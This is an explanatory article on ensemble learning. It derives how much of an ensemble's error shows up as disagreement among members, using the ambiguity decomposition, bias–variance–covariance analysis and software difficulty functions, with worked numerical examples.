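# How much of an ensemble's error disagreement can detect, and how much it cannot

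## Ensembles, disagreement and the three parts of error

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that answer the same input. When one model answers the same question several times, each of those answers also counts as a member. A rule, usually an average for numbers and a majority vote for categories, merges the members' outputs into one combined answer. Engineers build ensembles because different members' mistakes partly cancel out if the mistakes are different. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for combining the outputs of language models, and states that the gain is largest when the members err differently, even if there are only a few of them.

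Ensembles also let an observer detect some errors without knowing the right answer. If two members give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes. The share of an ensemble's error that disagreement reveals depends on how the members came to differ and on what kind of error they make.

### How members come to differ

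The older methods vary the training data, the examples from which a model learns. Bagging trains each member on a random resample of one data set. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, also restricts each tree to random subsets of the input features. Boosting trains its members one after another, focusing each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) describes a common way to build an ensemble of neural networks, which is to train one architecture several times by the same procedure and change only the random seed. The members then differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of the training process. Other designs vary the architecture, the data, the training settings or the objective.

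Language models can differ more deeply, because separate companies build them. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such ensembles, lists architecture, size, training data and training method among the reasons the models' responses differ. A single model can also supply all the members. Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, works with repeated samples, with different models, and with one model that receives different evidence each time. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, have one model answer several framings of the same yes-or-no question and take the majority answer.

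### The error of a member and the error of the combined answer

An input's label is its correct answer. A loss measures how badly a prediction misses the label. The usual loss for numerical predictions is squared loss, the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual loss is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A quantity is label-free if someone can compute it from the members' outputs alone.

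An ensemble's error can mean the average loss of its members or the loss of their combined answer, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five members predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 where the label is 10. Four of them are wrong, but the average of the five predictions is exactly right. The same can happen with votes. If each of three members errs on a different question, the majority is right every time. But if two of the three make the same mistake on a question, the vote is wrong, and its loss on that question is higher than the members' average loss. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole theory on comparing the two losses.

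### Why people check agreement

Disagreement is useful as a sign of error because labels are often expensive and sometimes unavailable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how human supervision falls behind when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise, and notes that open-ended work often lacks labels for its intermediate steps. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues applied it to the harder problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

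One response is to let models check models. Language models now grade benchmarks, filter training text, supply reward signals for training other models and monitor systems in use. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) attributes the appeal to models being cheap, fast and plentiful, which human annotators are not. Models also review software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the amount of code per engineer at the company had grown by 200 per cent in a year, and many proposed changes were skimmed when they needed a close reading. Anthropic responded with a team of AI agents that look for bugs in parallel and then verify what they find, while a person makes the final decision on approval.

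Ordinary users also see agreement presented as a sign of quality. Microsoft offers a mode in its Copilot research tool that sends one question to a GPT model and a Claude model simultaneously, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Microsoft says this lets the user choose between the reports, or combine them, with higher confidence. Agreement alone cannot show whether that confidence is deserved. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, two models that agree may both be right or may both have made the same mistake.

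### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of a prediction into noise, bias and variance. For example, someone could use five glass thermometers in a room to predict what an accurate reference instrument will record one minute later. The reference instrument's reading is the label.

Draughts will shift the temperature a little during that minute, so even the best possible prediction from what anyone can know now will miss by some amount. This unavoidable error is the noise. The five thermometers also differ slightly, because their tubes vary in bore and people vary in how they read a scale. The variance is the spread of such predictions around their central value, over many repetitions of the process that produced them.

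Bias is the gap between that central value and the best possible prediction. *A Procedure for the Effective Recalibration of Liquid-in-Glass Thermometers* (Wise, 1991) describes a source of bias in old glass thermometers. The glass slowly relaxes after manufacture, which changes the bulb's volume. If the bulb shrinks, the mercury stands higher and every reading rises by the same amount. Suppose five thermometers from one batch have bulbs that have shrunk alike, so that in a room at 20.0 degrees they read 20.4, 20.5, 20.5, 20.5 and 20.6. Anyone who compares them will see close agreement and will probably trust the average of 20.5. The comparison can't reveal the half-degree error because the thermometers share it. Wise's remedy is to check the thermometer's reading in a bath of crushed ice and distilled water, whose temperature is known to be zero. The ice bath works like a label because it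 provides a known answer from outside the set of instruments.

This case fits the definition of systematic error in the JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement. Systematic error is the component of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, across repeated measurements. Its causes may be known or unknown, and repetition alone does not reveal it.

Noise needs more care with models than with thermometers, because for many tasks the labels come from people who disagree. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) splits a data set by how far its human annotators agree. Where they agree, it takes the majority label as the truth; where they do not, it compares the models with the full spread of judgements. If six in ten annotators would call a comment offensive, and the label is the verdict of one annotator picked at random, the best possible predictor answers "offensive" and is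 still wrong four times in ten. If all five members of an ensemble gave that answer, they would agree perfectly and would all be wrong just as often.

So disagreement between members reveals variance, but not noise or bias. It can also miss some of the variance, because two or three members can err in the same direction by chance, and their outputs then look just as they would if the process itself were biased.

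### Bias is relative to what varies

Bias is a property of the process that produces an ensemble's members, not a fixed property of a model, and it changes with what that process holds constant. Wood and colleagues note that the randomness in a bias–variance analysis can come from the training data, the random weights of a network, or any other chance element in the learning.

A neural network trained to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass may learn to respond to the grass. Retraining it with ten random seeds may produce ten networks with the same fault, which is then bias relative to that training process. If each of the ten is instead trained on photographs from a different region, and some of the regions are dry, the fault appears in some networks and not in others. It is now variance, and disagreement between the networks can reveal it, even though the original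 network has not changed.

Measurement laboratories have long had terms for this. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, an international standard, distinguishes repeatability conditions, where every influence on the measurement stays constant and adds nothing to the variability, from reproducibility conditions, where some or all of them vary and add to it. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, from the US national measurement institute, warns that a "random" component may become "systematic", or the reverse, when the quantity is used differently in the measurement.

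Repeated sampling of one language model is close to the repeatability end. The weights stay the same across samples, so a false date that the model gives every time is bias, and a hundred more samples will not expose it. A second model from another developer might give the right date, and the error would then show up as disagreement. But whatever the developers have in common, such as large amounts of the same public text, still does not vary, and language models from different companies share many of their errors. A claim about an ensemble's bias is therefore incomplete without a description of what differed between the members.

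### What disagreement might reveal

People may use disagreement to learn whether some member is wrong, whether the combined answer is wrong, or how often either happens. Disagreement provides evidence of a different strength for each.

If a question has one right answer and two members of an ensemble give conflicting answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Answers can differ in wording without conflicting, as "Paris" and "the French capital" do. When only two answers are possible, exactly one of the disagreeing members is wrong, but when there are more, both may be. Any difference between numerical predictions also proves that at least one is wrong, but such predictions almost always differ, so only the size of the difference is informative. Agreement does not prove that any member is right.

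It is much harder to tell from the outputs whether the combined answer is wrong. After a three-to-two vote, we know that somebody erred but not which side. A second set of five thermometers, cheap and badly made, might read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 in the same room at 20.0 degrees. Their average is exactly right despite the wide disagreement, whereas the aged batch's average is half a degree off even though its readings almost completely agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels of AI judges: errors peculiar to one judge create disagreement and tend to average out, but errors common to all the judges remain after averaging, and the judges appear to agree.

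An ensemble's error rate can sometimes be estimated over many inputs even when it is impossible to tell which individual answers are wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) examines whether a model's agreement with the majority could stand in for its accuracy when no answer key is available, using four AI models that read the directions of symbols on eye-test charts. The difficulty is that models can also be wrong when they agree. If two members disagree on a tenth of the inputs, at least one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, but the outputs alone do not determine how many errors there are in the other nine tenths.

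### The exposed share and the hidden share

The exposed share of the members' error is the part that shows up as disagreement, and the hidden share is the rest. For right-or-wrong answers, suppose a member errs on 20 questions in a hundred and another member answers 12 of those 20 differently. The exposed share of the first member's errors is then 60 per cent, and the hidden share is 40 per cent. For numerical predictions, the exposed share is the members' spread around the combined answer divided by their average loss. Under squared loss, it is less than 2 per cent for the aged thermometers and 100 per cent for the badly made ones.

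Measuring disagreement requires no labels, but calculating the exposed share does, because it depends on the total number of errors. Exposing an error also only makes it possible to catch. Someone still has to work out which of the conflicting answers is wrong, and some conflicts will arise on questions that the member under scrutiny got right.

Both shares are fractions of the members' error, not of the combined answer's error. The ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, relates the two errors exactly when numerical predictions are scored by squared loss and combined by a plain average. Averaging removes the exposed part of the members' error, and the hidden part is the error of the combined answer.

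## Exact identities for averaged numerical predictions

The ambiguity decomposition takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, began by noting that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. To make that precise, they measured how much an ensemble's members differ on one input by the members' average squared distance from the combined answer, called the ambiguity.

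### The proof

Suppose m members predict p₁, p₂, …, pₘ for one input. Let a be the plain average of these predictions and y the label. The distance from a member's prediction to the label splits into two steps, one from the prediction to the average and one from the average to the label:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − a) + (a − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − a)² + (a − y)² + 2(a − y)(pᵢ − a)

Now average each term over the members. The left side becomes the average member error, and the first term on the right becomes the ambiguity. The second term is the same for every member, so averaging leaves it as it is. In the last term, 2(a − y) is also the same for every member, and it multiplies the average of pᵢ − a. That average is zero, because the predictions average to a. The last term therefore vanishes, which leaves

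average member error = ambiguity + squared error of the average

In Krogh and Vedelsby's form of the same identity, the squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the ambiguity.

The derivation doesn't involve probability, so the result holds for every realisation of the forecasts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) notes this when it applies the same algebra to a group of AI forecasting agents. The members need not be independent, equally good or even competent. In *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013) prove the version for weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative, sum to one and are the same in all three terms.

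The ambiguity does not depend on the label y, so anyone who has the outputs can compute it. Because the squared error of the combined answer is never negative, the ambiguity is a lower bound on the average member error. The gap between the two is exactly the squared error of the combined answer. A user of the combined answer would most like to know this error, but it can't be computed from the outputs alone.

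The exposed share for numerical predictions follows directly:

exposed share = ambiguity ÷ (ambiguity + squared error of the average)

Krogh and Vedelsby used the split between label-free and labelled terms to estimate an ensemble's error. Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, so ambiguity can be measured as accurately as anyone likes, and the scarce labels are needed only for the members' errors. They trained five small networks to imitate a square wave from 200 examples, holding some back from each network to test it. Subtracting the ambiguity from the errors on those held-back examples gave an estimate that agreed well with the ensemble's true error.

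### Four predictions and four possible truths

Suppose four members predict 11, 12, 13 and 16. Their average is 13, and their distances from it are 2, 1, 0 and 3. The squares of those distances are 4, 1, 0 and 9, and the average of these squares, 3.5, is the ambiguity.

If the true value is 10, the members miss by 1, 2, 3 and 6, and their squared errors of 1, 4, 9 and 36 average 12.5. The combined answer misses by 3, so its squared error is 9. Adding the disagreement of 3.5 gives 12.5, as the identity requires. The exposed share is 3.5 ÷ 12.5, or 28 per cent. If the true value is 13, the combined answer is exactly right and the exposed share is 100 per cent, even though the predictions and their disagreement are the same as before.

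| True value | Ambiguity | Squared error of the average | Average member error | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 9 | 12.5 | 28% |
| 12 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 78% |
| 13 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 49 | 52.5 | 7% |

An observer can't tell from the four outputs alone which row applies. The identity implies that the combined answer's squared error is never higher than the members' average, but it can be higher than the best member's. In the first row, the combined answer has a squared error of 9 and the members average 12.5, but the member that predicted 11 has a squared error of only 1.

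Over many inputs, the exposed share should be total ambiguity divided by total member error. If the four predictions occur twice, once with a true value of 10 and once with 13, this pooled share is 7 ÷ 16, or about 44 per cent, while the average of the two separate percentages is 64 per cent. The pooled share is the right measure of how much of the total error is due to disagreement, because it gives large errors their full weight.

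The exposed share can also be raised by making the members much worse, without improving the combined answer. If the lowest prediction moves from 11 to 3 and the highest from 16 to 24, the average is still 13, so if the truth is 10 the combined answer's squared error is still 9. But the ambiguity rises to 55.5, the average member error to 64.5 and the exposed share to 86 per cent. Wood and colleagues warn against maximising diversity for its own sake, and this is a simple case of what can go wrong.

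Close agreement can be just as uninformative. With two members, the ambiguity is a quarter of the squared difference between their predictions. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses this case to prove that two separately trained models must agree closely on most inputs if each is nearly as accurate as any model in some class and their midpoint belongs to the same class. The midpoint then cannot be much more accurate than the two models, so the ambiguity must be small. But the whole class may be poor at the task, in which case the models will agree closely and both be badly wrong.

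### Splitting the error of one member

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of predictions and one label. We can't use it to predict how the ensemble would perform if we built it again, or to find where the hidden part of the error comes from. For that we need the older decomposition into noise, bias and variance, which *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) derives for squared loss.

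They first separate out the noise. Among all predictions that someone could make from the input, the one with the lowest expected squared error is the average label for that input; call it y*. The expected squared error of any fixed prediction p is then

(expected square of y − y*) + (p − y*)²

The proof writes y − p as (y − y*) + (y* − p), then squares and averages. The cross term vanishes because the labels average to y*. The average of (y − y*)² is the noise, s.

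The second step allows for the prediction itself to vary. Suppose that repeating the process that produces a member gives predictions whose average is the central prediction. Splitting p − y* at that central prediction makes another cross term vanish, and the expected squared error of a member becomes

s + b² + v

where b is the bias and v is the variance. Some of the literature, including Wood and colleagues, uses the word "bias" for b².

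This is the same algebra as in the ambiguity decomposition. Wood and colleagues point out that if the "process" is picking one of m finished models at random, then the central prediction is the ensemble's average, the variance is the ambiguity, and one decomposition turns into the other. They differ in that an observer can see how far a finished ensemble's members are from their own average, but not the central prediction of the process, which is an average over ensembles that nobody built.

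Nearest-neighbour prediction, which Geman and colleagues discuss, shows how a bad predictor can have almost no variance. The method predicts a new input's label by averaging the labels of the k most similar training examples. With k = 1, the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set, so its variance is typically large. If k equals the number of training examples, the method ignores the input and predicts the overall average label, which hardly changes from one large training set to another. Members of an ensemble of such predictors, each trained on fresh data, would agree almost perfectly on every input. Nearly all their error would be bias and noise, so almost none of it would show up as disagreement.

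Noise can make up most of the error that disagreement cannot detect, even when the combined prediction is as good as it could be. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the ambiguity decomposition to AI models that forecast yes-or-no events, where each prediction is a probability and the label is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to an event whose real chance is 75 per cent. Their average is 0.75, so no forecaster could do better. The ambiguity is 0.0225, but the expected squared error of the average is 0.1875 because the event either happens or doesn't. The members' expected squared error is the sum of the two, 0.21, and disagreement detects about 11 per cent of it.

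### From one member to an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has m members, all with the same bias b on some input. Member i predicts y* + b + uᵢ, where uᵢ is its random deviation from the central prediction y* + b. Each deviation averages zero over repetitions and has variance v. Any two members' deviations have covariance c, which is the average of their product. The covariance is positive if two members tend to deviate in the same direction, and zero if they deviate independently. The label is y* + e, where the noise e averages zero, has variance s and is unrelated to the members' deviations.

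A single member's error is b + uᵢ − e. When we square this and average over repetitions, the products of different terms average to zero, which leaves

expected member error = s + b² + v

The combined answer's error is b + ū − e, where ū is the average of the m deviations. To find the variance of ū, square the sum of the deviations. The result contains m squares, each averaging v, and m(m − 1) products of two different members' deviations, each averaging c. Dividing by m² gives v/m + (1 − 1/m)c, so

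expected combined error = s + b² + v/m + (1 − 1/m)c

The ambiguity decomposition holds on every repetition, so it also holds on average. Subtracting the combined error from the member error gives

expected ambiguity = (1 − 1/m)(v − c)

Both s and b² cancel in that subtraction. Doubling the common bias would make the combined answer worse but leave the expected disagreement unchanged. A larger covariance, by contrast, raises the combined error and lowers the disagreement.

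The formula for the combined error is the bias–variance–covariance decomposition, which Ueda and Nakano (1996) introduced to machine learning in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) traces an equivalent in economics to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, where spreading money over many shares reduces the risks peculiar to each company but not the risk common to the whole market. The paper also derives the expected ambiguity in terms of variance and covariance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* derives the same expression for panels of AI judges, using the correlation between judges, c/v, in place of the covariance.

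Wood and colleagues arrange the same quantities differently. In their bias–variance–diversity decomposition for squared loss,

expected combined error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

where diversity is the expected ambiguity. With a common bias, this is s + b² + v − (1 − 1/m)(v − c), which equals Ueda and Nakano's expression. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* gives this form for interchangeable agents, leaving out the noise by taking the outcome as fixed. Ueda and Nakano's version is the more convenient one for asking what error remains in the combined answer. Wood and colleagues' version starts from the members' error and shows how much of it disagreement accounts for, so it leads directly to the exposed share:

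(1 − 1/m)(v − c) ÷ (s + b² + v)

The two versions have different bias terms when members have different biases. Suppose one of two members always predicts one unit too high and the other always one unit too low. Each has a squared bias of 1, so Wood and colleagues' average bias is 1. But the members' average is exactly right, so Ueda and Nakano's bias term is 0. Wood and colleagues call the difference between the two terms the disparity. It is the average squared distance between the members' central predictions and their average, and it adds to the expected ambiguity.

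Disagreement can therefore expose bias that members do not share, as in ensembles of models from different developers, whose central predictions will rarely coincide. In that case, b in the formulas above becomes the bias of the members' average, which is the only part of the bias that disagreement cannot detect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* includes a term for unshared bias because even AI judges whose overall scales match may each score a particular prompt too high or too low. Without that term, consistent differences between judges could be mistaken for random error.

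### Why more disagreement can mean a worse answer

The combined answer's error equals the members' average error minus the ambiguity, which measures their disagreement. So if two ensembles have equal average member error, the one with more ambiguity has the better combined answer. Disagreement on an input can still be a warning that the answer may be wrong, as people commonly treat it, because that use compares different inputs to the same ensemble, and the members' average error varies across inputs.

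For example, suppose five independent members have no bias and there is no noise. Each member's variance is 1 on an easy input and 20 on a hard one, so the expected ambiguity is 0.8 on the easy input and 16 on the hard one. Averaging removes far more error on the hard input but also leaves more, since the combined answer's expected squared error is 0.2 on the easy input and 4 on the hard one. Ranking the two inputs by disagreement would therefore rank them correctly by the combined answer's error, even though the identity subtracts the disagreement in both cases.

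The ranking works here because only the variance changes. On a third input with variance 1 and a common bias of 5, the expected ambiguity is again 0.8, as on the easy input, but the combined answer's expected squared error is 25.2. Ranking by disagreement would tie the worst of the three answers with the best. Krogh and Vedelsby state that an input with large ambiguity always has a large average member error, but that low ambiguity does not imply low error.

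They used the ambiguity term, which measures disagreement, to choose training examples. They started with a single labelled point on the square wave, then repeatedly drew 800 random inputs, found the one on which five networks disagreed most, and added it, with its label, to the training set. The resulting ensembles had significantly lower error than ones trained on randomly chosen points, and their results varied less between runs. In their plot of an ensemble on this task, ambiguity and error rose and fell together quite closely, although not perfectly. A simple curve with no noise is a favourable case, because flexible networks can fit it and much of their error differs from one network to the next.

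A shared bias can also cancel when the ensemble estimates a difference. If every member overestimates two numbers by the same amount, the estimated gap is free of that error. *Wrong Together* (2026), which studies ensembles of models that simulate users, compares estimates of levels with estimates of contrasts, which are differences between levels. It scores disagreement by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the full ensemble, disagreement scored 0.87 on contrasts, 0.16 higher than on levels. The formulas predict a higher score on contrasts whenever the members' shared error is similar for the two levels being compared, although some of the shared error in the study varied between countries and so would not cancel.

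### What additional members can and cannot show

Multiplying the ambiguity by m/(m − 1) gives an estimate of v − c that is correct on average and varies less as the number of members, m, grows. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the typical error of the estimate on one input is about 47 per cent of the true value with ten members and 14 per cent with a hundred.

But the better the measurement, the less it has to do with the combined answer. The combined error can also be written as

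s + b² + c + (v − c)/m

Only the last term depends on the quantity that disagreement measures. Dividing the expected ambiguity by m − 1 gives exactly (v − c)/m, so an observer can estimate the term without labels. It is the part of the members' separate errors that remains after averaging over a finite number of members. It shrinks towards zero as members are added, while s + b² + c does not change.

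If s is 1, b is 2, v is 5 and c is 1, the expected member error is 10 for any number of members.

| Members | Expected ambiguity | Exposed share of member error | Combined error | Part of the combined error that disagreement can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 20% | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 32% | 6.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 36% | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 39.6% | 6.04 | 0.04 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 40% | 6.00 | 0 |

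The exposed share rises with every member added, towards a ceiling of (v − c) ÷ (s + b² + v), which is 40 per cent here, while the estimable part of the combined error falls from a quarter of the total towards zero. With a hundred members, an observer knows very accurately how much the individual members scatter, but almost nothing about the 6.04 units of error in the answer people will use. In Wood and colleagues' experiments with large ensembles of decision trees, the remaining error was almost entirely bias.

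*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) proves a related result for classifiers whose scores are averaged. Adding members makes it easier to recognise inputs on which the members' scores vary widely, but this variation then provides less information about errors beyond what the averaged output already provides. The bound on that extra information shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of members. The proof assumes normally distributed scores and fixed variances, and the paper does not claim that the result holds for real detectors in general.

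The disappearance of v − c also changes which members are worth having. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, solved a simple model of ensemble learning exactly and found that large ensembles do better with members that over-fit, or follow the noise in their training data too closely. Over-fitting adds variance, but a large ensemble averages most of it away if the members over-fit differently, so a designer can accept more variance in exchange for less bias. Such an ensemble has a high exposed share and a good combined answer, unlike the one with predictions of 3 and 24, where the extra disagreement did not reduce bias.

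### Randomness that all members share

The covariance c counts as variance in Ueda and Nakano's formula. But adding members does not remove it from the combined answer, and it never produces disagreement, so it behaves like bias for someone with only one ensemble.

The most common source is a training set shared by all members. Suppose somebody trains ten networks on the same data, changing only the random seed. Given that data, the networks' deviations are independent and scatter around a central prediction that depends on the training set. The variance of this central prediction across possible training sets is c, and the networks' average variance around it is v − c.

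The owner of the ten networks has a single training set, so the distance between its central prediction and y* is a fixed error common to all ten. The square of that distance, averaged over the training sets the owner might have had, is b² + c.

Bagging only partly avoids the problem. Wood and colleagues formally model it as drawing one training set at random and then drawing a random resample of that set for each member, so every member still depends on the same original set. If that set contains no cold days, no resample will contain any.

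An observer who has only the outputs cannot tell whether b² + c is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* likewise concludes that AI judges' scores and disagreement cannot identify an error that all the judges share and that varies with the response, unless there is an external anchor or a further assumption about the errors' structure. *Wrong Together* tested one such anchor. It estimated the bias for each question from seven countries with known results, then subtracted it from the estimates for other countries. The mean absolute error of the level estimates fell from 0.194 to 0.129. When it instead subtracted offsets from unrelated questions as a check, the error rose to 0.246. Labels from other cases can therefore correct a shared bias, provided those cases have the same bias.

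### What depends on squared loss and averaging

The proof of the ambiguity decomposition relies on the cross term vanishing, which requires both squared loss and averaging. With squared loss, each member's deviation from the ensemble's prediction appears in the cross term only to the first power. Because that prediction is the average of the members' predictions, the deviations sum to zero.

If the combined answer is the median instead, the second condition usually fails. The median of 11, 12, 13 and 16 is 12.5, and the members' average squared distance from it is 3.75. If the truth is 10, the median's squared error is 6.25. These add up to 10, but the average member error is still 12.5. The missing 2.5 is the cross term, which depends on the label, so the members' error no longer splits into a label-free part and the combined answer's error. The median is closer to the truth than the average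 in this example, so the identity doesn't show that averaging is the best way to combine predictions. The identity still holds for weighted averages if the ambiguity and the average member error use the same weights as the combined answer.

Changing the loss can break the equality. Under absolute loss, which is the size of the miss without squaring, the four members miss a true value of 10 by an average of 3, and their average prediction also misses by 3. All four predictions are above the true value, so their errors don't cancel and averaging doesn't reduce the loss, even though the members clearly disagree. For many smooth losses other than squared error, Audhkhasi and colleagues derive a bound and an approximation instead of an equality. Wood and colleagues recover exact versions for some losses by changing how the members are combined.

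Unlike the ambiguity decomposition, the formulas with s, b, v and c assume that the label's noise is unrelated to the members' deviations. This can fail if the members saw the test labels in training, because they may then reproduce an accidental error in a label and appear more accurate than they are. The formulas still hold for unequal variances and covariances if their averages replace v and c, while unequal biases add the disparity to the expected ambiguity. All of these formulas, including the ambiguity decomposition, require squared loss and an averaged prediction, so they don't apply to a majority vote scored by zero-one loss.

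## The limit for right-or-wrong answers

Ensembles often choose between categories, such as spam and not spam. Each member can give a probability for each category or a single choice. The ambiguity decomposition extends to probabilities, provided the ensemble combines them in a particular way. It has no counterpart for single choices scored by zero-one loss, so the share of error that disagreement exposes has to be calculated from how often a random member gets each question wrong.

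### Probability forecasts

The usual loss for a probability forecast is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the true class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1.

Wood and colleagues prove that any loss that splits additively into noise, bias and variance, as squared loss does, also has an ambiguity decomposition whose ambiguity term does not depend on the label. The ambiguity is the members' average loss when the combined answer is treated as the label. (For log loss, this means using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which extends log loss to labels that are themselves probabilities.) These losses also have a bias–variance–diversity decomposition.

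The theorem also requires the combined answer to be the prediction that minimises that average. Under squared loss, the combined answer is the plain average of the members' predictions. Under log loss, it is the normalised geometric mean, found by multiplying the m members' probabilities for each class, taking the m-th root, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which leaves 0.1 and 0.5 for class B. The geometric means are 0.671 for A and 0.224 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.894, gives 0.75 and 0.25. The members' odds for A are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the combined odds are 3 to 1.

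| True class | Average member loss | Combined loss | Ambiguity | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3993 | 0.2877 | 0.1116 | 28% |
| B | 1.4979 | 1.3863 | 0.1116 | 7% |

The ambiguity is the same in both rows because rescaling raises every class's probability by the same factor. Before rescaling, the logarithm of each geometric mean is the average of the members' log probabilities, so its loss would equal their average loss. Dividing by 0.894 lowers that loss by −ln 0.894, or 0.112, whichever class is true.

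Many people take the plain average of the probabilities instead. In this example, it gives class A a probability of 0.7, and its loss is lower than the members' average loss by 0.043 if A is true and by 0.294 if B is true. Wood and colleagues prove that under log loss the plain average never does worse than the members do on average, but the gain depends on the label. They don't claim that the geometric mean predicts better, and here it does only if A is true. Anyone who prefers the plain average can keep a label-free term by scoring the probabilities with squared loss.

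### Why a vote has no label-free term

Suppose three members vote A, A and B. If A is right, voting lowers the error from the members' average of one third to zero. If B is right, voting raises the error from the members' average of two thirds to one. The votes are the same in both cases, so no calculation using only the votes can determine whether voting lowers or raises the error.

Wood and colleagues prove that, under zero-one loss, the gain depends on the label for every rule for combining the members' answers, not just the majority vote. Their proof uses a 60–40 split, but the votes A, A and B also work. If a rule returned B, its error would be 2/3 above the members' average error if A is true and 2/3 below it if B is true. If a rule returned a third answer, C, its error would be above the members' average if A or B is true and below it if C is true. Returning a randomly chosen member's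 answer avoids this dependence, but only because the expected gain is then always zero.

The error rate of an ensemble's vote can depend heavily on which answer is correct. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, imagine an ensemble in which 51 per cent of the members always give one answer and 49 per cent always give another. The vote is never wrong if the majority's answer is always right, and always wrong if the minority's is, yet the members' average error rate is 49 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. A vote can be wrong only where at least half the members are wrong, so its error rate can't exceed twice their average, a limit the second case nearly reaches.

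Wood and colleagues still write the vote's expected error as noise plus bias plus variance minus diversity, but they redefine each term after the noise as an "effect", a difference between two error rates. The diversity effect is the members' average error rate minus the vote's. The terms add up to the expected error for any loss, because they are defined so that everything else cancels. However, measuring the effects requires labels, and the diversity effect is negative whenever the vote's error rate is higher than the members' average.

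So for right-or-wrong answers, disagreement does not measure how much combining the answers improves accuracy. It can still reveal individual members' errors, and the exposed share measures what proportion of them it reveals.

### The per-input error rate

The model for calculating this share comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped that in safety-critical systems such as flight control, separately written programs that voted on each output would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when programmers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this the difficulty function. For an ensemble,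 θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn member is wrong on x. E[ ] denotes an average over inputs, so E[θ] is the average member error rate.

Now draw two members independently. On a given input each is wrong with probability θ(x), so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

chance that both are wrong = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. If the two members' errors were independent over the whole set of inputs, the chance would be E[θ]² alone. Eckhardt and Lee compare the situation to tossing two similar coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If chance picks the condition, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so 26 per cent of the time, not 25. Members drawn independently therefore make independent errors only if θ is the same on practically every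 input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The difference can be large. In one of their hypothetical examples, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and θ lies between 0.01 and 0.1 on the rest. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under the model it takes seventeen programs.

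### How much other members can expose

For now, let each question have only two possible answers, so that two wrong members always agree. A second member then exposes a first member's error on x exactly when the second member is right, which has probability 1 − θ(x). Since the first member errs on x with probability θ(x),

exposed share with one other member = E[θ(1 − θ)] ÷ E[θ] = 1 − E[θ²] ÷ E[θ]

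The fraction E[θ²] ÷ E[θ] is the chance that another member repeats an error picked at random from those the first member makes.

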